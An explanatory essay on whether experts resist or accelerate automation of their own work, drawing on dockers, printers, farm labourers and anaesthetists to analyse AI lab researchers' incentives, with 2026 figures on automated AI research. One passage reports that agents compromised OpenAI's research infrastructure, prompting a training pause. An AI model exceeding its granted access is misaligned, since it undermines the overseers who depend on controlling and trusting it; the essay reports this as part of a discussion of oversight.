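# Do Experts Resist or Accelerate the Automation of Their Own Work? Historical Cases and AI Researchers

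## The question and how much of AI research is now automated

Automating AI research means using AI systems to design, run and interpret AI experiments. This is under way at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers and engineers at these labs, including safety staff, now hand much of their daily work to agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. The furthest stage of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn.

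Dock workers, printers, machinists, anaesthetists, flight engineers and programmers have faced machines that could do the core of their jobs. Some fought the machines, others bargained over them, and a few took them over or built them themselves. Their history is relevant to whether AI lab staff will slow down or speed up the automation of their own work.

The question concerns few jobs, since frontier labs employ only thousands of researchers. It matters because of what those researchers know and can do. Lab staff know how a lab trains and tests its models before any outsider does, and they carry out much of its internal oversight, meaning the checks that people or systems inside the lab make on its conduct and models. They can refuse a piece of work or leave, and the trouble this causes their employer gives them leverage. They can also turn to whistleblowing, an insider's report of wrongdoing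 or danger to someone able to act on it. When an agent takes over a research task, fewer people may be in a position to do any of these things.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise the same worry about knowledge. Labs use their newest systems internally first, so much of the automation could happen out of public sight. As people do less of the research, they would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. Losing a skill because a machine has taken over the practice is called deskilling. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so people inside the labs share the concern.

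### Two opposed claims

The short forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* argues that AI developers are unusual in accepting the automation of their own skills. Its author used to think AI development would obviously be the last job to be automated, since an AI that could do it could then automate everything else. The author changed their mind because current methods need a lot of data about a job, and for many jobs that data may arrive slowly. Collecting it may also require help from people who do the job now, and they may "try to stall for as long as possible" because they fear for their skills. People in AI accept that risk and automate whatever they can, and they put the most effort into their own field because they know it best.

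This is a few paragraphs of reasoning, with no data behind the part about attitudes. The prediction about order has better support. Chan and colleagues also think AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, automating it would give a company a large competitive edge, and AI companies have expertise in their own workflows and unmatched data on them. None of these reasons depends much on how researchers feel about automation. Rapid automation would therefore be weak evidence that researchers are willing, since a lab with reluctant staff might still automate quickly if agents can test a change, look at the result and try again.

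The opposite claim is that experts defend their work whenever they can. Automation can take away their job premium, which is what they earn in a job above what they could earn elsewhere, so a large premium gives them a motive to resist. Many occupations also have jurisdiction, a right recognised by law, contract or custom to be the ones who do a task, and a firm jurisdiction gives them the means to resist. AI researchers have a large premium, but no law reserves their work to licensed people. On this view, they may be cooperating now because they lack the means to resist or because the threat does not yet feel close.

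The words "whenever they can" make the claim hard to refute, because any case of acceptance can be explained afterwards by saying the workers were too weak to resist. A fair test needs separate evidence of whether they could have resisted. The two claims predict different things about the next few years. If AI developers accept the automation of their skills, they should keep contributing to it when agents reach the parts of the job that they value and that pay best. If they are like other experts, they should start at that point to withhold knowledge, insist on doing certain tasks themselves or ask for guarantees.

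### Five policies towards new machines

Both claims treat the reaction to a machine as a single choice between yes and no. Sumner Slichter, James Healy and E. Robert Livernash, who studied American labour relations, found more variety than that. In *The Impact of Collective Bargaining on Management* (1960) they sorted union policies towards new technology into five kinds. American industry offers an example of each:

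- **Willing acceptance.** The union lets the employer bring in the machine and usually expects a share of the gains. The United Auto Workers' 1950 contract with General Motors endorsed higher output per worker and gave members yearly raises.
- **Opposition.** The union tries to keep the machine out, as local painters' unions did when they banned the spray gun.
- **Competition.** Workers stay with the old method and try to make it cheap enough to survive. Hand glass-bottle blowers took wage cuts to hold out against bottle-making machines.
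- **Encouragement.** The union presses employers to mechanise. John L. Lewis's United Mine Workers did this in coal, preferring fewer miners on better pay.
- **Adjustment.** The union accepts the machine and tries to control who runs it and on what terms. The International Typographical Union claimed the Linotype, a typesetting machine, for its own members.

Willing acceptance was the most common of the five, which is evidence against the claim that experts always defend their work. The evidence is not conclusive, because many unions that accepted a machine were in growing industries where few members stood to lose their jobs.

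Encouragement is probably the category that best fits lab staff, but it fits poorly. Lewis decided for a whole workforce and could use a contract to get something in return. Researchers who set up agents to run their experiments mostly decide individually and have made no such exchange. The classification also has no category for workers who design the machine themselves.

### Four acts that "resist" and "accelerate" run together

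A person can speed up automation in one way while slowing it in another, so we need to distinguish four acts: using the tool, sharing knowledge with the people who build or train it, bargaining over the terms of its introduction, and campaigning over how fast the technology as a whole develops.

Use of AI is the easiest thing to measure, and it is heavy at the labs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth of coding agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers reached $23,000. Use on this scale shows that staff are not boycotting the tools, but it is weak evidence of what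 they want, because a researcher who dislikes agents still has to keep up with colleagues who run four at a time.

Much of what an experienced researcher knows is tacit knowledge, know-how that they use but have not written down, such as a feel for why a training run is going wrong. They could use agents all day without sharing it. At OpenAI, teams used to share some of this know-how at office hours, where they helped researchers whose experiments had broken. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding sessions. Researchers seem to be asking agents for this help instead. It is not clear from the report whether the experts who used to give it wrote down what they knew or the agents worked it out from the code.

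The printers bargained by accepting the machine and asking for something in return. The nearest evidence from a lab points the other way. The Rundown AI describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent would trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Their answers weren't binding, and the jobs they would give up were presumably other people's. Still, workers who meant to bargain over jobs would be unlikely to start by offering to cut them.

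Researchers who use AI to speed up their work can also campaign for a slower pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, over one weekend in September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how AI was speeding up its research and Pachocki published an essay on the dangers. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for coordinated pacing, and lab staff have issued their own statement. This need not be hypocritical, because a researcher who gives up agents alone falls behind and changes nothing, while a slowdown that binds every lab lets each one keep its place. Supporters give safety as their reason, so the campaign is not, on its face, a defence of jobs.

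### How far automation had gone by late 2026

The highest reported levels of automation are in writing code. According to figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Writing code is only one part of research, and the labs have begun to publish measures of the other parts.

OpenAI reported in September that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without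 anyone stepping in 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI.

Success rates vary widely around these averages. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that serves a trained model to its users. A researcher can more or less safely leave an agent to watch a training run overnight, but would be unwise to let it rewrite the serving system unsupervised.

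The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to delegate. People tend to delegate what they expect to work, so the success rate on all two-to-four-hour research tasks is probably lower. The mix of delegated tasks also changed between March and October, and OpenAI cannot say how much of the rise came from stronger models and how much from better choices about what to delegate. Even if it all came from better choices, more work would still be getting done without people.

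In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic instead tried to measure how much of all its AI research and development is done by AI. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in some detail in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels. Its model, Claude, then examined how staff do the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude grader rated each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

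By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was fully autonomous. Claude did the rating, which is an obvious weakness, but Anthropic's index weights tasks by the human time they take, which keeps large numbers of trivial tasks from inflating the result.

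METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether any of this makes research faster. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly fifteen employees. By its estimate, the company's models were getting better at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. He also notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind it.

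Suppose agents did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before. Research would then go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. If the true acceleration is near METR's central estimate and AI explains most of it, a good part of the gain must come from tasks that people still lead with an agent's help. This is a rough check at best, because progress on benchmarks is an imperfect measure of the speed of research.

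Google DeepMind's account was more reserved. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model it released in October, includes the heading "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The report then says that AI is taking over some components of the work while people remain involved. At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind attributed Gemini's latest gains to recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, which adds that agents already control part of the computing resources used to develop the next models. The two statements may be compatible, since newer models had come out in between. But the October statement comes from a formal assessment, while the November one was part of a public account of the company's success.

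OpenAI's percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because OpenAI measures how many delegated tasks succeed and Anthropic measures shares of working time. All three labs say people remain involved in the research. At OpenAI and Anthropic, which have earlier figures, the share of research that agents handle rose steeply within a year.

### What lab staff still do

OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment or system, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents are now active in all six. High-level planning, though, makes up a minimal fraction of the text they produce, and OpenAI states that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. (The volume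 of text is a crude guide here. A decision to drop a project can fit in one line.)

OpenAI has used its power to pause. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

Staff also step in when agents' work goes wrong. Between January and July, over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still failed some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Researchers complain that agents have poor judgment, though at least one doubts that humans will remain better at coming up with ideas.

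Much of the work left to people is approval. Anthropic describes a case, retold by The Rundown AI, in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer only had to approve or reject the repair, but needed to know enough about the pipeline to decide correctly.

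## Who gains when the work is automated

If agents take over research, lab staff stand to lose the extra pay their jobs offer over other work, which gives them a reason to slow automation. But many also own shares in the lab, which may rise if automation succeeds. Which incentive is stronger depends on how much money each involves and on whether one person's resistance would make any difference.

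### A condition for resisting

A simple inequality combines these considerations. It is only an illustration, since its terms are hard to measure for lab staff. Someone who cares about nothing but their own income resists automation if

q(L − G) > c

- **L** is the job premium they lose if automation goes ahead.
- **G** is what they gain from it, for example through shares or a buy-out, which is a payment for giving up a job or the rights that go with it.
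- **q** is the amount by which their resistance lowers the chance of automation.
- **c** is what resisting costs them, such as lost wages or a damaged career.

To derive the condition, let p be the chance of automation if the person cooperates. Cooperating has an expected value of p(G − L). Resisting lowers the chance to p − q, so its expected value is (p − q)(G − L) − c, where c is what the person gives up by resisting. The person does better by resisting when the difference, q(L − G) − c, is above zero. This difference does not depend on p, so someone who thinks automation is nearly certain has as much reason to resist as someone who thinks it unlikely, as long as each could lower the chance by the same amount.

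A researcher who earns $1m a year more than she could elsewhere and expects the job to last another four years has an L of $4m.

| Who is deciding | q | L | G | q(L − G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher alone, with no shares | 0.001 | $4m | $0 | $4,000 |
| Each member of a group that acts together | 0.5 | $4m | $0 | $2m |
| The same group, offered a partial buy-out | 0.5 | $4m | $3m | $500,000 |
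| The same group, with shares that gain more than the jobs are worth | 0.5 | $4m | $6m | −$1m |

On her own she complies, because the $4,000 at stake is roughly what she earns in a day and refusing to work on agents would cost her far more. The group has $2m per member at stake, but anyone who doesn't help resist gets the same protection, so the group also needs a way to hold its members to a decision. Resisting would make the people in the last row poorer even if it cost them nothing, so they would do better to help automation along.

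A lone worker may still resist when doing so carries almost no risk. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports that some young employees are sabotaging their companies' AI rollouts. An employee who quietly ignores a chatbot risks little and usually has no stake in its success, so even a tiny q can be enough.

A formula like this can fit almost any behaviour with some choice of numbers, so it is useful only where we have evidence about L, G, q and c that doesn't come from the behaviour itself. The best such evidence is about farm labourers.

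### Threshing machines and the value of other work

Labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots in August 1830, and by 1832 more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking had followed across 45 counties. The rioters' targets included threshing machines, which separate grain from chaff. Threshing by hand had provided up to half of labourers' winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive.

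Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate machines, then compared those locations with riot records for 9,674 parishes. The probability of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one.

That comparison alone could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil, which affected where the machines went but had no other obvious link to rioting. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and Britain's heavy clay soils were poor for wheat. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The heavy-soil parishes also had fewer riots in 1830–32, although they had been no calmer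 than other places before 1830. This is good evidence that the machines were a cause of the riots.

The size of the effect is less certain. The soil method gives an estimate of more than six extra riots per recorded machine. With an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, that implies about 0.4 extra riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. Many machines never appeared in an advertisement or a survey, so the estimate for each recorded machine partly reflects the effect of unrecorded ones.

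Caprettini and Voth then divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. Labourers there could more easily move to a town and find other work, so they lost less when a machine arrived (their L in the condition was smaller). The effect of machines was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land. Labourers had often kept a cow or some sheep on the commons, and without them they had less to fall back on.

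Both results come from simple comparisons, because the soil method is too weak in half the sample. Caprettini and Voth call the results suggestive. Parishes near towns may have differed in other ways.

The rioters were rural workers and local craftsmen. Farm labourers weren't experts, and farmers could replace hand threshers with horses, women and boys. This limits what the study tells us about AI researchers. A labourer who moved to a factory town might earn about as much as before, whereas experts earn a premium for a particular skill and would recover much less of it in another job. But the labourers risked a punishment that no researcher faces. A special commission passed 252 death sentences. That they rioted anyway suggests that anger, or an expectation of not getting caught, mattered as well as the money at stake.

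### The West Coast dockers sell their work rules

The labourers of 1830 got no share of the savings, which went to farmers and landowners. In 1960 the dock workers of the US West Coast negotiated a share. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, bargained with the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the employers.

The union had built up rules that kept more men at work than the job needed. One limited a sling load, the cargo a crane lifts at one time, to 2,100 pounds. Others required dockers to take cargo off a pallet, put it on the dock and load it again. By custom, eight men worked in the hold at each hatch. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports that in 1957, after a study of where shipping was going, the union informally decided to let employers "buy out the property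 rights" that dockers held in these rules. Union leaders saw that trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo, and they feared the government might step in if they refused to change.

The text of the deal is in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960). Employers gained the right to use labour-saving machines, change working methods and set larger loads, subject to safety rules and limits on each man's workload. Multiple handling ended, and the minimum number of men in the hold fell to four. In return the employers agreed to pay $5m a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5m. The fund paid for benefits such as early retirement and for a weekly pay guarantee.

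The guarantee was narrow. It covered fully registered men already on the docks, "minus attrition", so a man who retired or left passed nothing on to a successor. It applied only when new methods, not slack trade, reduced the hours of work. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. The union could also lose up to $13,650 of the employers' payments for each day of an unauthorised stoppage, which raised the cost of resisting later.

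By Keesling's figures the coast's longshore payroll was about $98m in 1960, so employers bought out the rules for roughly 5% of their wage bill each year. That looks cheap given what happened to productivity, as his data show:

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons handled per hour of work | 0.84 | 1.17 | 4.70 |
| Hours worked | 23.8m | 26.7m | 12.0m |
| Labour cost per hour | $4.13 | $5.89 | $15.53 |

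Hours fell to 21.2m in 1962, then recovered as trade grew, and passed the 1960 level in 1965. So over the first six years the dockers received money from the fund and lost little work. By 1963, according to Air Freight News, the union was complaining that employers were raising output by giving men heavier work instead of mechanising, and demanding that they bring in forklifts and other equipment faster. A group whose G exceeds its L should behave like this, although the dockers also had reason to protect their backs from the heavier work.

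The 1966 renewal raised the employers' payments to $6.9m a year. A man of 62 or over with 25 years' service could leave with $13,000, but the sum fell by $83.33 for every month he stayed on, up to a total reduction of $3,000. The new contract also dropped the wage guarantee. Hours then fell from 24.3m in 1969 to 19.7m in 1970. The union had accepted machines while it had a guarantee and plenty of work, but in July 1971 it began a strike that lasted 134 days in all, with container work and a pay guarantee among the main issues. It won a guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week for fully registered men, financed partly by a charge on containers.

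Keesling estimates that employers saved almost $4.1bn in labour costs between 1960 and 1977. From 1960 to 1971 they had promised the mechanisation fund $62m in new money, about 1.5% of that. This comparison overstates the employers' gain, because it assumes that shippers would have sent as much cargo at the 1960 rate of handling and ignores the cost of ships, cranes and containers. Dockers also took part of the gain as wages. The total payroll nearly doubled and prices roughly doubled, so dockers as a group earned about the same in real terms for half the hours.

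FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a San Francisco local history page, is more critical, describing the agreement as the union's submission to a speed-up of work and to new divisions within the workforce. Even if the more favorable view is right, the people who would have become dockers in the 1970s lost those jobs and got nothing in return, because they had no vote in 1960.

### The East and Gulf Coast dockers refuse to sell

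Sixty-four years later, the dockers' union on the other coasts, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), by contrast declared that it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, according to The Maritime Executive. In October 2024 about 45,000 of its members struck for three days. Fortune (2025) reports that they returned to work after employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The two sides gave themselves until 15 January 2025 to reach an agreement on automation.

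The ILA and the employers settled a week early. The contract bans fully automated terminals and equipment for its whole term, and Supply Chain Dive (2025) gives the definition of "fully automated" as "devoid of human interaction". According to Fortune's source, employers got more freedom to introduce other technology but must hire workers when they do. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) gives the example of semi-automated cranes on rails. So the ILA gave way on semi-automation in return for jobs. The ILA's *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen’s Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract, which runs until 30 September 2030.

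Both unions could close a coast, so a difference in q doesn't explain why one accepted automation in return for money and the other refused. How the money was paid probably explains more. The West Coast fund promised men money if new methods cut their hours or when they retired, which added to G. The 2025 contract mainly raises the wages of people who keep working. At 2,000 hours a year, annual pay at the top rate rises from $78,000 to $126,000, and a docker replaced by a machine loses all of it. The raise therefore adds to L and should make members more determined to resist automation in 2030. It also increases what employers would gain from automating.

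The ILA also had political help. In December 2024, President-elect Donald Trump met its leaders and came out strongly against port automation. Employers who might have waited out a second strike had less reason to expect the government to take their side.

### The New York printers trade machines for guarantees

New York's newspaper printers could at first keep a machine out of the building. They belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six and led by Bertram Powers. TIME's *Unions* describes how the *New York Post* tried to install a typesetting computer in the 1960s. The union demanded half of the savings in wages. The paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, refused to pay anything while its finances were shaky, and gave up the computer. An employer has to fund a buy-out from what the machine saves, so a union can demand so much that the employer prefers to do without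 the machine.

The union's formal position then grew stronger in 1965, when the city's newspapers gave up their right to introduce new forms of automation in bargaining, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. But typesetting machines kept improving. According to an account quoted by History of Information, Powers slipped into a trade show in September 1973, disguised as an apprentice, to look at the latest one, and a salesman told him that it could make union printers irrelevant. In May 1974 Big Six struck the *Daily News*, and the paper could still print two million copies a day with all of its printers on strike.

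A strike could no longer stop that paper, so the printers' q had fallen sharply, but they still got a remarkable deal. TIME's *The Press* reported that members voted 1,009 to 41 for an eleven-year contract that let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* fully automate production. Powers won guarantees of lifetime employment for hundreds of printers in his negotiations with the *Times* that year.

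The *Times* most likely agreed to this, despite the printers' apparent weakness, because their earlier contracts still restricted the machines. A publisher might print through a strike, but it wanted the union's signature so that it could use the new equipment every day without a fight. A printer with a job for life also has an L close to zero, at least for income, and so has little reason to keep fighting. The union got a similar guarantee the same year at the *Washington Post*, which had about 1,000 printers. About 20% of those with regular positions took a buy-out at the signing, according to APWU (2003), the American postal workers' union.

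The printers' craft did not survive. *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020), by Bolshevik Tendency, a Trotskyist group hostile to the union's leaders, reports that the *Times* went from 1,200 union printers in 1960 to barely 300 around the time the union merged into a larger one in the 1980s, though some of that decline may have come before 1974. Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021) similarly concludes that the unions of New York's printers and dockers had some success in protecting members' jobs but less in preserving blue-collar jobs for later generations.

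### Pay and shares at the labs

Pay at the labs makes L large. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports an average cost to the company of more than $100,000 per employee per month, or over $1.2m a year. This average doesn't show what a typical employee takes home, but it suggests that the $4m in the example is not far-fetched.

Shares may increase G further. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees held about 1.8 billion options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price, here $2.91 on average) and over 1.1 billion other share awards. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, puts the total value of these holdings at $232bn, or about $44m for each of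 the company's 5,300 employees.

Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10m and 600 early ones have more than $100m. That leaves close to half of the staff with less than $10m. Some of the holdings may belong to former employees, in which case the $44m average is too high for current staff.

Only the part of this wealth that depends on automation belongs in G, but that part could be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan for recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. If investors believe this, the share price already reflects some chance of success and would fall if staff delayed the work.

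We can calculate how much automation would have to add to the share price to make up for a lost job. With L at $4m:

- Someone with $44m in shares breaks even if automation makes them worth 9% more than they would be otherwise.
- Someone with $10m needs 40% more.
- A recent hire with $1m needs 400% more, or five times the price.

Early employees at the labs probably gain from automating their own jobs, while recent ones may well lose. If money drives attitudes there, resistance should appear first among new staff with few shares.

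Money from selling shares doesn't count toward G, because an employee keeps it whether or not agents take over. Fore reports that staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings. Someone who has sold $20m of shares depends less on the company's success and can also afford to lose the job, so the listing may have left such people freer to object.

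When a job ends, employees normally keep only their vested shares, which they have earned outright by staying long enough. Some lab contracts have made keeping even these conditional on silence. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that stock there vests only after six months, so he left with none. An employee who lost the job to an agent at that stage would have the full L and no G, like the lone researcher in the first row of the example. Share awards protect only people who have already stayed long enough, and they contain no promise like the one the *Times* printers had, which held even when machines took over the work.

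Owning shares doesn't give staff a veto either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Employees receive a special class of stock that gives them votes on a few matters but no economic rights.

Researchers who resist automation at only one lab also risk the value of their shares. If a rival automates anyway, they lose the job premium along with everyone else in the industry, and shares in their own lab probably fall because it held back.

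As on the docks, people who have not yet been hired may lose first. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as agents spread. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Graduates who aren't hired get no shares in the company and have no labor to withhold from it.

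Some researchers who already have jobs think they have less and less time to earn a premium for their expertise, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, and some want equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Trading wages for equity is sensible, since automation threatens their wages but may raise the value of the shares.

### Staff who would give up the money

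Some lab staff say these gains don't motivate them. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would give up all his equity without hesitation if that raised the chance of surviving AI by 1%, and that he expected many colleagues across the industry would do the same. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes his statement from a CNN report.

Nobody can accept Thomas's offer, so he risked little by making it. Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence. He feared for the safety of AI, so he gave up his salary and left two months before his first shares would have vested. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he still has a financial interest in the race he condemns.

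The condition needs another term to cover people like this. Let V be the value that someone puts on humanity's survival and r the amount by which their resistance raises the chance of it. They resist if

q(L − G) + rV > c

Suppose Thomas's shares are worth the company average of $44m. Giving them up to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point implies a V of at least $4.4bn. If a researcher with the same V could raise the chance of survival by one in a million by refusing to work on agents, her refusal would be worth $4,400 to her, again about a day's pay. Even someone very frightened has little reason to refuse alone, and a much better reason to campaign for a slowdown that binds every lab, where r could be far larger.

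For some staff r may even be negative, because they believe that their own lab is more careful than its rivals and that slowing it down alone would make things worse. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic itself holds this view and will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Someone with $44m in shares has a financial interest in believing this, though that doesn't make the belief wrong.

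Researchers also have non-financial motives to automate their work. Axios reports that top researchers also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Lilian Weng, who co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Researchers who want to see a problem solved also gain if agents solve it faster.

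Staff who do want to resist may have little time to do so. Some told CNN that their leverage falls as AI gets better at training and improving itself, and a researcher who had recently left a top company expected that labs would be able to replace many employees with models. If they are right, q and r are both shrinking, and resisting will be worth less next year.

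## Who decides whether the machine may be used

Dockers and printers held off machines mainly by threatening to strike. Doctors and pilots have also had rules about who may do a task. Under such a rule, an employer can buy a machine that does the task but has no right to use it without a doctor or pilot. The rule raises q, the effect of resistance on the chance of automation, without a strike.

### How an occupation comes to own a task

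The sociologist Andrew Abbott set out the best-known theory of these rules in *The System of Professions* (1988). He called jurisdiction "the link between a profession and its work" and argued that occupations compete for it, because one can take over a task that another controls. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) summarises where occupations make their claims. In law, an occupation seeks a statute or licence that reserves the task for its members. In the workplace, it relies on custom about who does what. It also tries to persuade the public that only its members do the task properly, and public support often helps it win legal protection.

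Few occupations get full control of a task, so most disputes end in a partial settlement. A senior profession may direct a junior one that does some of the work, which Abbott called subordination. A profession may also keep control of the knowledge and let others practise. Two professions can divide a task into equal parts or serve different clients. The weakest position is an advisory one, with only the right to interpret or modify what somebody else does.

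Kroezen and colleagues found seven countries where nurses could prescribe medicines, some independently and others only under a doctor's supervision. In most of these countries, doctors kept most of the control. Nurses seemed to get broader rights where the change was meant to improve efficiency, which suggests that a profession has the least control over who may do its work when whoever pays for that work wants it done more cheaply.

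Professions also give tasks away on purpose. Abbott thought they needed to pass "dangerously routine work" to assistants, because doing it all day makes experts look less expert. That work can also go to a machine. For *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* (2026), Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres that use AI to outline healthy organs on scans, so that the radiation beam can avoid them. Staff used to draw these outlines by hand on up to a hundred images per patient. They were overwhelmingly positive about the AI, and one oncologist said they could no longer do without it. Oncologists still approve every outline and the treatment plan.

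All five centres had used the tools for at least a year, so the interviews provide little evidence about places where AI worked badly. But the findings fit Abbott's account well, because the staff welcomed a machine that did the drawing and left the decision to them.

### Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave patients propofol, a sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations, and monitored their oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. A gastroenterologist or a nurse could operate it with no anaesthetist in the room, so it threatened more than anaesthetists' routine work.

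The American Society of Anesthesiologists took its objections to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale. *ASA Responds to FDA’s Rejection of Johnson & Johnson’s Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, from Becker's ASC, reports that the society complained of too little safety data and of limits on how the device measured blood oxygen. The FDA's outside advisers recommended approval anyway. The agency rejected the device in 2010, according to *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System*, from AORN, the US association of operating-room nurses.

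Johnson & Johnson appealed and won approval in 2013 by accepting limits. Clinics could use Sedasys only for simple examinations of the bowel or upper gut, and only in fairly healthy patients. Clinics also had to keep an anaesthesia doctor or nurse on call. PublicSource's *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* quotes the company's Sedasys manager calling the narrow approval "comforting to anesthesiologists".

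Even so, the price should have attracted buyers. AORN's *The Sinking of Sedasys* (2024) puts the cost of the machine at $150 to $200 per case, against $600 to $2,000 for an anaesthesia professional, a saving of at least $400. Americans have about 14 million colonoscopies a year, so using the machine instead of a professional for a tenth of them would have saved more than $500m.

The saving, however, went to insurers rather than clinics. Insurers typically paid one sum for the procedure, including drugs and equipment, and paid the anaesthetist a separate fee. A clinic that switched to Sedasys saved the insurer that fee but had to cover the machine's disposable parts out of its own payment. It might also have paid up to $200,000 for the machine. Loma Linda, a Californian hospital, first used Sedasys for every eligible patient, but after seeing the added cost and set-up time, it used the machine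 only for people who were hard to sedate.

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in March 2016. The company denied that safety was the reason, and it was cutting jobs and restructuring its device business at the time. It told Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital that had used the machine in more than 8,000 procedures and liked it, that the decision was purely economic. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study* gives the root cause as "No market demand" and lists the anaesthetists' opposition under that heading.

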